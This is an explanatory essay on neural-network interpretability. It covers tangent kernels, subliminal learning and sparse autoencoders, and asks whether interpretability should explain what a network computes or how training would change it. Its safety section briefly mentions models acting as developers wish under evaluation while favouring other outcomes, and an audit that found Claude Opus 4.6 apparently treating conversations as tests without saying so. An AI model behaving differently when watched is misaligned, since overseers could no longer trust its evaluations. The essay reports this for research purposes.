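# Should interpretability describe what a network computes or how its parameters would change?

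## Background: activations, parameters, gradients and the two questions

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what goes on inside neural networks. It is needed because engineers write a training procedure, which then sets millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what such models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

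Most current interpretability work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says, roughly, that a network learns parameters that implement an algorithm, which turns an input into an output by transforming the network's internal activations step by step. Researchers usually take a trained network, run inputs through it and try to break the activations into meaningful parts. A smaller body of work starts from the parameters, or from the gradients that training uses to adjust them. In either case, the choice of what to analyse is separate from the choice of what question to answer.

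### A network with two weights

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and usually applies some simple nonlinear function. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations. In the smallest useful case there is one input x, one internal activation h and one output f(x):

h = max(0, a·x)

f(x) = b·h

Let the parameters be a = 2 and b = 3. An input of 1 then produces an activation of 2 and an output of 6, an input of 2 produces an activation of 4 and an output of 12, and an input of −1 produces 0 for both. The activation is different for each input, while the parameters stay the same unless the network is trained. A large language model also has activations and parameters, but far more of them, and its output is a list of scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

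Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is y = 5. With the squared-error loss ½(f(x) − y)², the network's loss on this example is 0.5. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The output rises by 3 for each unit of a and by 2 for each unit of b. Since the output is too high by 1, the gradient of the loss is also (3, 2). A gradient step subtracts η times the gradient entry from each parameter, where η is a small number called the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the step changes a to 1.97 and b to 2.98, and the output at x = 1 falls from 6 to about 5.87.

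Training consists of many such steps, each on one example or a small batch. In finetuning, the developer applies the same procedure to an already trained network, using a smaller and usually narrower dataset.

### How a step on one input moves the output on another

The step above used only the example x = 1, yet it also lowered the output at x = 2, from 12 to about 11.74. Both outputs depend on the same two parameters, so correcting one disturbs the other. The size of the disturbance follows from an object that Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. For a network with a single output, the tangent kernel of two inputs is the inner product of the output's gradients at those inputs:

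K(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x')

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) of two inputs x and x' is a sum over all parameters. Each parameter's term is the rate at which the output at x changes with that parameter, multiplied by the same rate at x'. "Empirical" means that the gradients come from an actual network of finite size, at its current parameter values.

The rule for a training step then takes two lines. The gradient of the squared-error loss at x is (f(x) − y)·∇f(x), so the step changes the parameters by −η(f(x) − y)·∇f(x). A small change in the parameters moves the output at x' by the inner product of that change with ∇f(x'). Putting the two together, the output at x' moves by about

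−η K(x, x') (f(x) − y).

If the output at x was too high and K is positive, the output at x' comes down as well. (The ½ in the loss matters here. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, defines squared error without it, which puts an extra factor of 2 into the result.) In the two-weight network K(x, x') equals (a² + b²)·x·x' whenever both inputs are positive, and zero if either is negative. The step on x = 1 therefore has these effects:

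| Input x' | Output before | K(1, x') | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13 | −0.13 | −0.1294 |
| 2 | 12 | 26 | −0.26 | −0.2588 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small discrepancies arise because the rule is first-order, meaning it uses slopes but not curvature. At x' = 2 the error is 0.0012. With a learning rate ten times larger, the prediction is −2.6 and the true change is −2.48, so the error is a hundred times larger. Ren derives the same scaling for networks in general, with a leftover term of order η².

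The formula is slightly longer for a language model, because the output is a list of scores and K(x, x') becomes a matrix. Ren writes the change in the model's log-probabilities at x' as a product of three factors. One is the gap between the prediction at x and the correct answer. Another is the kernel, which determines how that gap affects the scores at x', and the last adjusts for what the model already predicts at x'. Barez and colleagues derive a version for losses, in which a step on one example changes the loss on another by about −η times the inner product of the two loss gradients, so a positive product means the step lowers the other example's loss.

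Ren interprets the kernel as a model-specific measure of similarity between inputs. In an example from handwritten digit classification, one deliberately large training step on an image of a 4 raised the network's probability for the label "4" on both that image and an image of a 9. The network's output on an image of a 0 barely changed. People also see a 4 as more like a 9 than a 0, but the kernel is computed from gradients alone.

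Each training step changes the parameters, and K depends on them, so K computed at one step may not describe the rest of the run. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinitely wide layers the kernel stays constant throughout training, so a single table of K describes the whole run. In finite networks, K changes during training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that theorems about this limit may explain why wide networks converge but not how networks learn new features, which is much of what interpretability researchers care about.

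Finetuning looks more favourable to first-order approximation than training from scratch, since the parameters start from a good solution and often move little. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during finetuning, but mostly in overall size, and its cosine similarity to the initial kernel can stay above 0.99. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), first-order approximations of four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters had errors between roughly 0.0007 and 0.02 on a sentiment task and a coin-flip task. These tests are mild, and are probably weak evidence about finetuning that changes a model's behaviour broadly. The guarantees in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly depend on a penalty that keeps the parameters close to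 where they started. Ren's analysis also leaves out momentum, the running average of past gradients that popular optimisers add to each step.

### Two questions, and a third between them

The computation question is what the network, with its current parameters, computes on an input and by what steps. For the two-weight network, the full answer is that it replaces negative inputs with zero, doubles the result, and then triples that.

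The change question is how the parameters, and through them the behaviour, would change if the network were trained on given data. The table of predicted changes above is an answer for one step on one example. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with chatbots that refuse harmless requests, poses nearly the same question, namely how training on one prompt and answer affects the prediction for another prompt. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2025) use the change question to propose an explanation for an error in which a finetuned model answers one question with phrases or facts that belong to the answer to another.

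Several researchers have complained that the field focuses mostly on the computation question. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) say that mechanistic interpretability has made real discoveries but lacks a theory of when and how features emerge. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise observes that the field has generally described what trained networks have learned and seldom how the mechanisms formed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the criticism most sharply in *Position*, where they contrast asking what computations a model performs with asking why those computations developed. Their second question is about a training run that has already happened. The change question covers that case and also the case where a developer has a model and a dataset but has not yet started training.

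Researchers can also ask what would happen if they altered the parameters in a way they chose. This question falls between the other two, and people can easily mistake it for the change question. Researchers often make such alterations, for example when they ablate a component (delete it or overwrite its output) to see what breaks. In the two-weight network, setting either a or b to zero makes every output zero, so by that test the two weights matter equally. However, the training step on x = 1 moved a by 0.03 and b by only 0.02. If the correct answer had been 6 instead of 5, the step would have moved neither weight, but the result of the ablation would have been the same.

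The data and the current gradients determine how training changes the parameters. The tangent kernel has two factors: ∇f(x) fixes the direction in which training on x moves the parameters, and ∇f(x') measures how the output at x' responds to a change in them. An experimenter who chooses the parameter change learns how the output responds to it, but not which change training would have made.

Barez and colleagues make a related point about induction heads, which are components of language models that help continue repeated sequences. After "A B C", for example, they help the model predict C when "A B" appears again. Ablating such a head in a finished model shows that the behaviour depends on it at that point in training, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to appear. To test that, Olsson and colleagues in 2022 modified the architecture so that the mechanism could form within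 a single layer, then let training find the parameters. One-layer models acquired an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual.

### Object and question

Crossing the two objects with the two main questions gives four combinations, and methods exist for all of them.

| Object analysed | Computation question | Change question |
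|---|---|---|
| Activations | Sparse autoencoders | Projection of training data on persona vectors |
| Parameters and their gradients | Parameter decomposition | Influence functions; kernel eigenanalysis |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights and, if the method works, match the network's mechanisms. A persona vector is a direction in activation space associated with a character trait such as malice or sycophancy, and projecting training data onto it gives a score for how strongly the data would push a model towards the trait. Influence functions estimate how some quantity would change if one training example had more or less weight. Kernel eigenanalysis is used to find the dominant patterns in the table of K over a dataset.

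The label "parameter space" is misleading for the lower left cell. Parameter decomposition works entirely on weights, but it describes what the frozen network does, not which way the next gradient step would go. In the opposite corner, the persona-vector method makes a forecast about training without computing a parameter update. It relies on a strong correlation that Barez and colleagues report between personality changes during finetuning and movement along the relevant vector. Such a forecast can be useful, but its accuracy depends on how well the correlation holds on the next dataset.

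Kernel eigenanalysis is harder to classify. It analyzes a table of training effects, but *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) uses it to look for features that a trained network has already learned, which is a question about what the network computes.

### Why the change question matters for safety

Two tasks in AI safety depend on the change question, and developers cannot yet do either reliably. The first is predicting what finetuning will do. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which finetuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses experiments in which finetuning on insecure code shifted a model along an "evil" persona direction, with effects far outside programming. Tests after finetuning find only the side effects that someone thought to test for, and Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem predicting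 which capabilities finetuning can bring out. The second task is noticing when training changes a model's goals, meaning the outcomes its behaviour favours across many contexts. Behavioural tests may miss such a change, because a model could act as its developers wish under evaluation while favouring different outcomes elsewhere. A signal inside the network would help most if it appeared while someone could still stop the training run. But according to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective, because researchers first identify a mechanism in the finished model and then trace it back through saved checkpoints.

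## Why two networks that compute the same thing can learn differently

The case for treating the change question separately rests on a short argument:

1. Inner products of gradients determine the first effect of a training step on a network's outputs.
2. The network's outputs and activations do not determine those inner products.
3. A description of what the network computes can therefore miss what finetuning will do to it.

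For plain gradient descent with small steps, the opening claim is the tangent-kernel rule, under which training on x changes the output at x' by about −η K(x, x')(f(x) − y). A very small example proves the claim about outputs and activations. The conclusion is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as a description.

### Two networks with identical activations

Take a network with two inputs, s and t, two internal activations and one output:

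h1 = w1·s,  h2 = w2·t

f(s, t) = v1·h1 + v2·h2

Let v1 = w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 in both networks. Network A has v2 = 0 and network B has v2 = 5. Because w2 is zero, h2 is zero on every input and v2 has no effect on the output. Both networks compute f = s, with activations h1 = s and h2 = 0, so no set of inputs would reveal a difference in their outputs or activations.

The gradient of the output has four entries. Those for v1 and w1 both equal s, and the entry for v2 is w2·t, which is zero. The entry for w2 is v2·t, which is zero in A but 5t in B. Multiplying the entries in pairs and adding them up gives the kernel:

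K = 2·s·s' + v2²·t·t'

Suppose we train both networks for one step on the input (1, 1), with a correct output of 2, the loss ½(f − y)² and a learning rate of 0.01. Both initially output 1 for that input, so f − y is −1, and the output at any other input should rise by 0.01 times K.

| Test input | Output before | K in A | K in B | A after the step | B after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 27 | 1.0201 | 1.2701 |
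| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0201 | 1.0201 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The values in the bottom row are exact. In B, the step raises w2 from 0 to 0.05 and leaves v2 at 5, so the output at (0, 1) becomes 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. In A, the gradients for w2 and v2 are both zero and stay zero however long training continues. If training continues in tiny steps until both networks fit the example, A computes 2s and still outputs 0 at (0, 1), while B outputs about 0.92.

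Activations are not enough here because they supply only one of the two factors in each weight's gradient. The gradient is the activation coming into the weight multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to what comes out of the weight. For w2, that sensitivity is v2, which no recording of activations contains.

The example is contrived, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to finetune language models with fewer resources, has the same structure. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to a weight matrix the product of two much smaller matrices. One of the two normally starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect on the outputs at first, but the size of the other matrix's entries affects how fast the adapter learns. Ordinary trained networks may contain fewer weights like v2, since many developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. If fitting the data didn't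 require a large v2, weight decay would slowly turn B into A.

### The same outputs in larger networks

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys the many ways in which different parameters can produce the same outputs. Some of these differences don't affect learning. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with their weights only reorders the gradient. Kim (2026) shows in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that rescaling does affect learning in attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. A head compares a "query" with a "key", each produced by its own weight matrix. Multiplying the query matrix by c and dividing the key matrix by c leaves every output the same, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c.

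Kim proves that such rescalings can put a model's heads in any order of gradient size. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling typically replaced two of the three heads with the largest gradients. It also changed the average first-order effect of a training step on the product of the paired matrices by a factor of 10 to 23. Kim chose these rescalings deliberately, but in eight public models, Kim had to rescale the paired matrices by at most about 16% to balance them.

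Rescaling also changes the queries and keys, so this is evidence only that a network's outputs don't determine its gradients. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) makes a related point, that each way of parameterising a function has its own hidden activations. The stronger claim, that activations don't determine the gradients either, needs an example like A and B.

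Kim uses these results to argue against gradients. If a measurement depends on arbitrary units, it is not a property of the function the network has learned. That is a good objection to using the size of their gradients to decide which heads matter. It is a much weaker objection to using gradients to study how the parameters would change, because the optimiser works in the same arbitrary units, so rescaling the weights changes what the next training step will do.

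Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found language models with nearly the same outputs that responded very differently to finetuning. They trained one model of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they finetuned the models on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random initial weights to do the same imitation, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The researchers saw the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic. But the match in outputs was only approximate, and someone looking at the originally bilingual model's activations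 on Korean text might well have noticed what remained of its Korean.

### What a compact description leaves out

Given the architecture, loss and data, the full weights determine the gradients. Anyone who knew that v2 = 5 in network B could work out the table above. But a large language model has billions of weights, and interpretability researchers want to replace them with a description short enough to understand, so the dispute is over what that description should keep.

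A decomposition that keeps only the weights the network needs on its current inputs would discard v2, because deleting v2 from B changes no output. It would therefore give A and B the same description. This is an inference from the example, not a finding about any published method. The methods behind *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) require the parameter components to add up to the full weights, so v2 would have to appear somewhere in the sum. But they also score each component's causal importance, which is how much the network needs it on a given input. The score for v2 would presumably be close to zero on all inputs, so a researcher who read only the high-scoring components would still miss it.

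Researchers who work with activations have a better reply. They could set h2 to 1 by hand, which would leave A's output unchanged and raise B's by 5. A description that included such interventions would distinguish the two networks and would contain the sensitivity needed to compute the kernel. The argument is therefore strong against descriptions that consist of recorded activations, but considerably weaker against descriptions of how the network responds when someone changes them. It is hard to know which changes to try, because a large model probably has far too many unused directions to test, and the finetuning data determine which of them will matter.

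### What the kernel leaves out

The kernel has the opposite weakness, because it does not show the steps by which a network reaches its output. Let network C have w2 = 5 and v2 = 0, the reverse of B. C multiplies t by 5, stores the result in h2 and then multiplies it by zero. It computes f = s, like the others, and its kernel is identical to B's. The training step on (1, 1) also changes its output at (0, 1) to 0.25. But unlike B's activations, C's contain t, and this is the kind of fact that most interpretability research is meant to find.

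The kernel does not even determine the output. If v1 in network A were −1, the network would compute −s instead of s, but K would be the same, because the signs cancel when the gradients are multiplied. Someone with only a complete table of K could not tell whether the network copies or negates its input. When Lin matched kernel eigenvectors to features in networks that do modular arithmetic, earlier research on the same task had already identified the algorithm that combines those features.

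### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which training data change a model in ways unrelated to the data's content. In the main experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference, such as for owls, writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out anything that refers to the preference. A "student" that starts as a copy of the same base model trains on the remaining numbers and acquires the same preference.

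*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 10,000 number sequences per dataset. Asked for its favourite animal, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4% with the most effective size of LoRA adapter and 10.3% with the largest. With full finetuning, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) differed between training and testing.

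Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why such a thing can happen at all. The kernel gives a short derivation of a simple case. Let the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and let the teacher take one small step, with learning rate ε, on an example x with correct output y. The teacher's output on some unrelated input u then moves by about −ε K(u, x)(f(x) − y). The student now takes one small step, with learning rate η, to match the teacher's output at u. Its error at u is the teacher's movement with the sign reversed, so the rule for a training step gives the change in the student's output at x:

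−ηε K(x, u)² (f(x) − y)

Because the square cannot be negative, the student's output at x moves towards y, or stays where it is if K(x, u) is zero, even though the student has never seen x or y. The derivation holds whatever u is about. The theorem covers networks with many outputs, but it also assumes shared initial parameters and single small gradient steps from that starting point. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for networks in which the student copies one set of outputs and improves on another.

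The guarantee is empty when the kernel is close to zero, which sometimes happens. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, which also covers ordinary networks, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave a teacher a hidden fault that made it confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The student started from the same parameters as the teacher but copied only its outputs on handwritten digits. Convolutional networks passed on practically none of the fault, while a narrow fully connected network passed on about 41% of it.

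Networks A and B show why a student's starting point matters. If the teacher is network B after its step on (1, 1), its output at (0, 1) is 0.25. When a fresh copy of B takes one step towards that 0.25, its output at (1, 1) also rises, from 1 to 1.0625. A student that starts as network A has no gradient at (0, 1), so it learns nothing. When the starting points differ, the square becomes a product of two different kernels, and that product can be positive, zero or negative.

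This fits the original results. As Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) mention in *Beyond Owls*, Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not transfer between different base models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer between small models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, though it was usually much weaker than transfer within the same model. Among students from the Pythia family whose preference exceeded that of every control model, the median gain in the probability of the target animal was 35 percentage points when the teacher came from the same model. It was 6 points when the two models shared initial weights but had seen their training data in a different order, and less than 2 points when the initial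 weights differed. In a second set-up, where students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. These results are compatible with the theorem, which makes a shared starting point sufficient for transfer but not necessary, but they mean that the theorem cannot be the whole explanation.

The theorem also does not identify which parts of the data carry the preference. Later in 2025, Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a small number of "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different preferences would have produced different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that masking these tokens during finetuning eliminated the effect. This makes sense, because the data at every other position are the same whatever the teacher prefers. But the signal may be cruder in some models. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences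 that copied only how often the teacher began with each number, and these kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains the effect in terms of activations. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's system prompt worked much like a steering vector, and that finetuning shifted the student's activations in a closely aligned direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the new behaviour. Across 16 animals, a preference was more likely to transfer if its vector steered the original model well.

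This last result counts against a strong reading of the argument, because an activation experiment before training helped predict what training would do. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further and try to forecast such effects from activations alone. But the correlation may be less informative than it looks, because Tang and colleagues also found one and could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference.

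Steering also seems to capture simple preferences better than more complex traits. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, then trained a student on the teacher's next-token probabilities for unrelated text. On familiar kinds of input, the student explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, and the best steering vector they could find explained 39%. On unfamiliar inputs, the student explained 29%, but the vector explained only 11%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on number sequences from this teacher replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names.

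### Beyond the first step

The theorem covers one training step, but real finetuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the first-order effect lasts over many steps. The teacher and student networks each had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on the digits. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to copy only the teacher's three spare outputs, on images of random noise. It still reached 55% accuracy on digits, where guessing would give 10%.

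On 78% of steps, the student's update also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But when the researchers removed the shared component from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. In this small network, a tiny first-order effect persisted and accounted for nearly all of the learning of digit recognition. In a similar experiment, however, Zhang and Chen found that students improved as the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, but got worse once it had moved so far that the first-order approximation was no longer accurate.

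The size of the difference also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its gradients. On its first step, Adam moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. In network B, w2 would therefore move by 0.01 instead of 0.05, and the output at (0, 1) would rise to 0.05 instead of 0.25. Network A would still give 0, so the plain kernel overestimates the difference between the networks by a factor of five.

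Researchers disagree about how much the choice of optimizer matters for subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent failed to transfer preferences because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates. Tang and colleagues did transfer them with plain gradient descent, using a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) combines Adam's rescaling, weight decay, changing gradients and higher-order effects into a single error term, which simplifies the mathematics but does not establish their combined size.

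Finally, the kernel changes during training, though sometimes this hardly matters. For network B, a kernel frozen at its initial values predicts a final output of 0.926 at (0, 1) after training in tiny steps, and the true value is 0.923. But in one of Lin's modular-arithmetic networks, a block of leading eigenvectors had little overlap at the start with the features it matched by the end, so the initial kernel would have predicted that part of training poorly.

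*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* reports that the kernel changes mostly proportionally when language models are finetuned, which would make all the predicted changes grow or shrink together. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* points to earlier experiments in which finetuning did not behave linearly, so a developer who relies on the initial kernel would need to recheck it during the run.

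## Decomposing activations: what it reveals and what it may miss

Recorded activations are an incomplete guide to what training will do, but most researchers record them to find out what the network computes now. The obvious unit to study is the neuron, a single entry in a layer's list of activations, but many researchers gave up on neurons because they often seemed polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, described by Sharkey and colleagues, is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being about tennis) than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap, which does little harm if only a few features are present at once.

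### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for these directions. Let x be the activations of one layer on one token. In a basic version, the SAE computes

z = max(0, W·x + c)

x̂ = D·z + b

The list z is much longer than x. Each column of D is a direction, and the matching entry of z determines how much of that direction goes into the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this sum small on average over many tokens:

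‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero. The columns of D are usually fixed at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking z and stretching D. To interpret an entry of z, researchers look at the texts on which it is largest and describe what those texts have in common.

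The reconstruction is never perfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million directions trained on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The directions also depend on the SAE's training text. SAEs had a good direction for refusing harmful requests when trained on chat-formatted text, but not when trained on general pretraining text.

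### Following the steps between features

In a language model, attention heads alternate with MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons that process each token's activations separately. SAEs can find features before and after an MLP layer, but they don't provide a simple explanation of how the earlier features produce the later ones. Each feature typically combines many neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the strength of the connection between two features changes with the input.

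Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this by changing the training target. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. If attention is held fixed, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is then the earlier feature's activation on this input multiplied by a measure of how well the direction it writes lines up with the direction the later one reads. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did roughly as well as SAEs or better on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

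Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer's MLP output and to those of all later layers. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·z(1) + D(2→ℓ)·z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·z(ℓ)

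Here z(1) lists the features that read from layer 1, and D(1→ℓ) contains the directions that they write at layer ℓ. Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer model in this way, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of their test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the model got right without being very confident.

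To study a single prompt, they add the remaining error back in and hold the attention patterns fixed, so the outputs match the original model's exactly. They can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt contains separate paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features that promote the word's first letter feed into a feature that promotes "DAG". The graph does not show why attention moved information from those words, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

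A transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs without following the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also perturbed features in the original model, and the effects mostly agreed with the graphs. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates a clear mismatch, using a two-layer network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output, but none of its second-layer features ever became active. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer that wrote the final answer directly.

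The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, and four directions of length 1 in four different layers have a combined length of only 2. Writing to extra layers with an already active feature therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature in a later layer. Real models also show signs of the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the contributions were spread fairly evenly. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody knows the true circuits in Gemma.

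### What developers use the features for

The most detailed results concern how models reach particular answers. According to a review on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku that used attribution graphs found mechanisms for multi-step reasoning, planning and suppressing hallucinations.

But the large laboratories have become less interested in complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after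 it happens. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less.

Anthropic's newer tools still work on activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model appeared to treat a conversation as a test without saying so. They corroborated these findings with other methods. A description can be useful in an audit like this even if it does not correspond to a step in the computation.

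### Features of the activations and features of the model

The main objection to SAEs as an account of the computation is that their training objective does not depend on what the network later does with x. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) use several examples to argue that methods which decompose one layer at a time will probably find features of the activations (patterns that help describe the statistics of x) instead of features of the model (the variables that its own computations use).

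Suppose a network adds two numbers, s and t, and all the data happen to lie on a circle of radius 1. The network doesn't use the circle when it adds them. But training an SAE on (s, t) favors giving each short arc of the circle its own direction, because a point on the circle then needs only one entry of about 1, while separate directions for the sizes of s and t could need entries adding up to 1.41. A researcher who saw these directions might conclude that the network represents angles.

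Chughtai and Bushnaq also consider a network that does use the curve but divides it up differently from an SAE. The SAE might cover the curve with 500 directions when the network's later layers rely on 100, with fine distinctions where they matter for the network's task and coarse ones elsewhere. Both sets of directions could describe the activations well, but only the later layers determine where fine distinctions matter.

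**Four coloured shapes.** Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read the colour and the shape separately. Let blue, red, square and circle be four directions of length 1 at right angles, so that the activation for a blue square is the blue direction plus the square direction. An SAE with room for four directions has two ways to reconstruct all the objects exactly (leaving out the constant b):

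| Dictionary | Entries active per object | Sparsity penalty, divided by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

SAE training will favor the second dictionary, which represents the objects as four unrelated items. Changing λ won't change this, because both dictionaries give exact reconstructions.

SAEs do not always combine features in this way. If three features from each of two groups were active at once, a dictionary of pairs would need nine active entries, while a dictionary of single features would need only six. Training the SAE would then favor single features, even if the network's later layers used the pairs. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore claim only that the sparsest description is not necessarily the one the network uses.

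**An approximation to x².** In the last example, ten neurons jointly approximate x², and the next layer reads a single combination of them. Three neurons are enough to show the problem:

h1 = max(0, x),  h2 = max(0, x − 1),  h3 = max(0, x − 2)

f(x) = h1 + 2·h2 + 2·h3

The output is exactly 0, 1, 4 and 9 when x is 0, 1, 2 and 3, with straight lines in between. At x = 3 the activations are (3, 2, 1). The output depends only on the activations' component along the output weights, (1, 2, 2). Adding (2, −1, 0) to the activations, for instance, would leave the output unchanged.

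Nothing in the activations singles out that direction. If the output weights were (1, 0, 0), the network would return x for positive inputs, with the same activations. An SAE would receive the same training data from both networks, so it could not find a feature for x² in only one of them.

With one output, a researcher could read off the weights. This would be much harder in a larger version of the example, where a layer of 40,000 neurons computes 80,000 such functions at once. Each function would be spread over ten neurons, so the ten-dimensional regions would have to overlap. An SAE might then find many directions that look meaningful because they respond to roughly the right inputs, but that connect to the next layer in a confusing way.

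The examples prove that a single layer's activations do not always determine which features a network uses. They do not show how often SAEs go wrong in real models, and Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed in the comments on their post that they had no knockdown argument.

### Using more of the network

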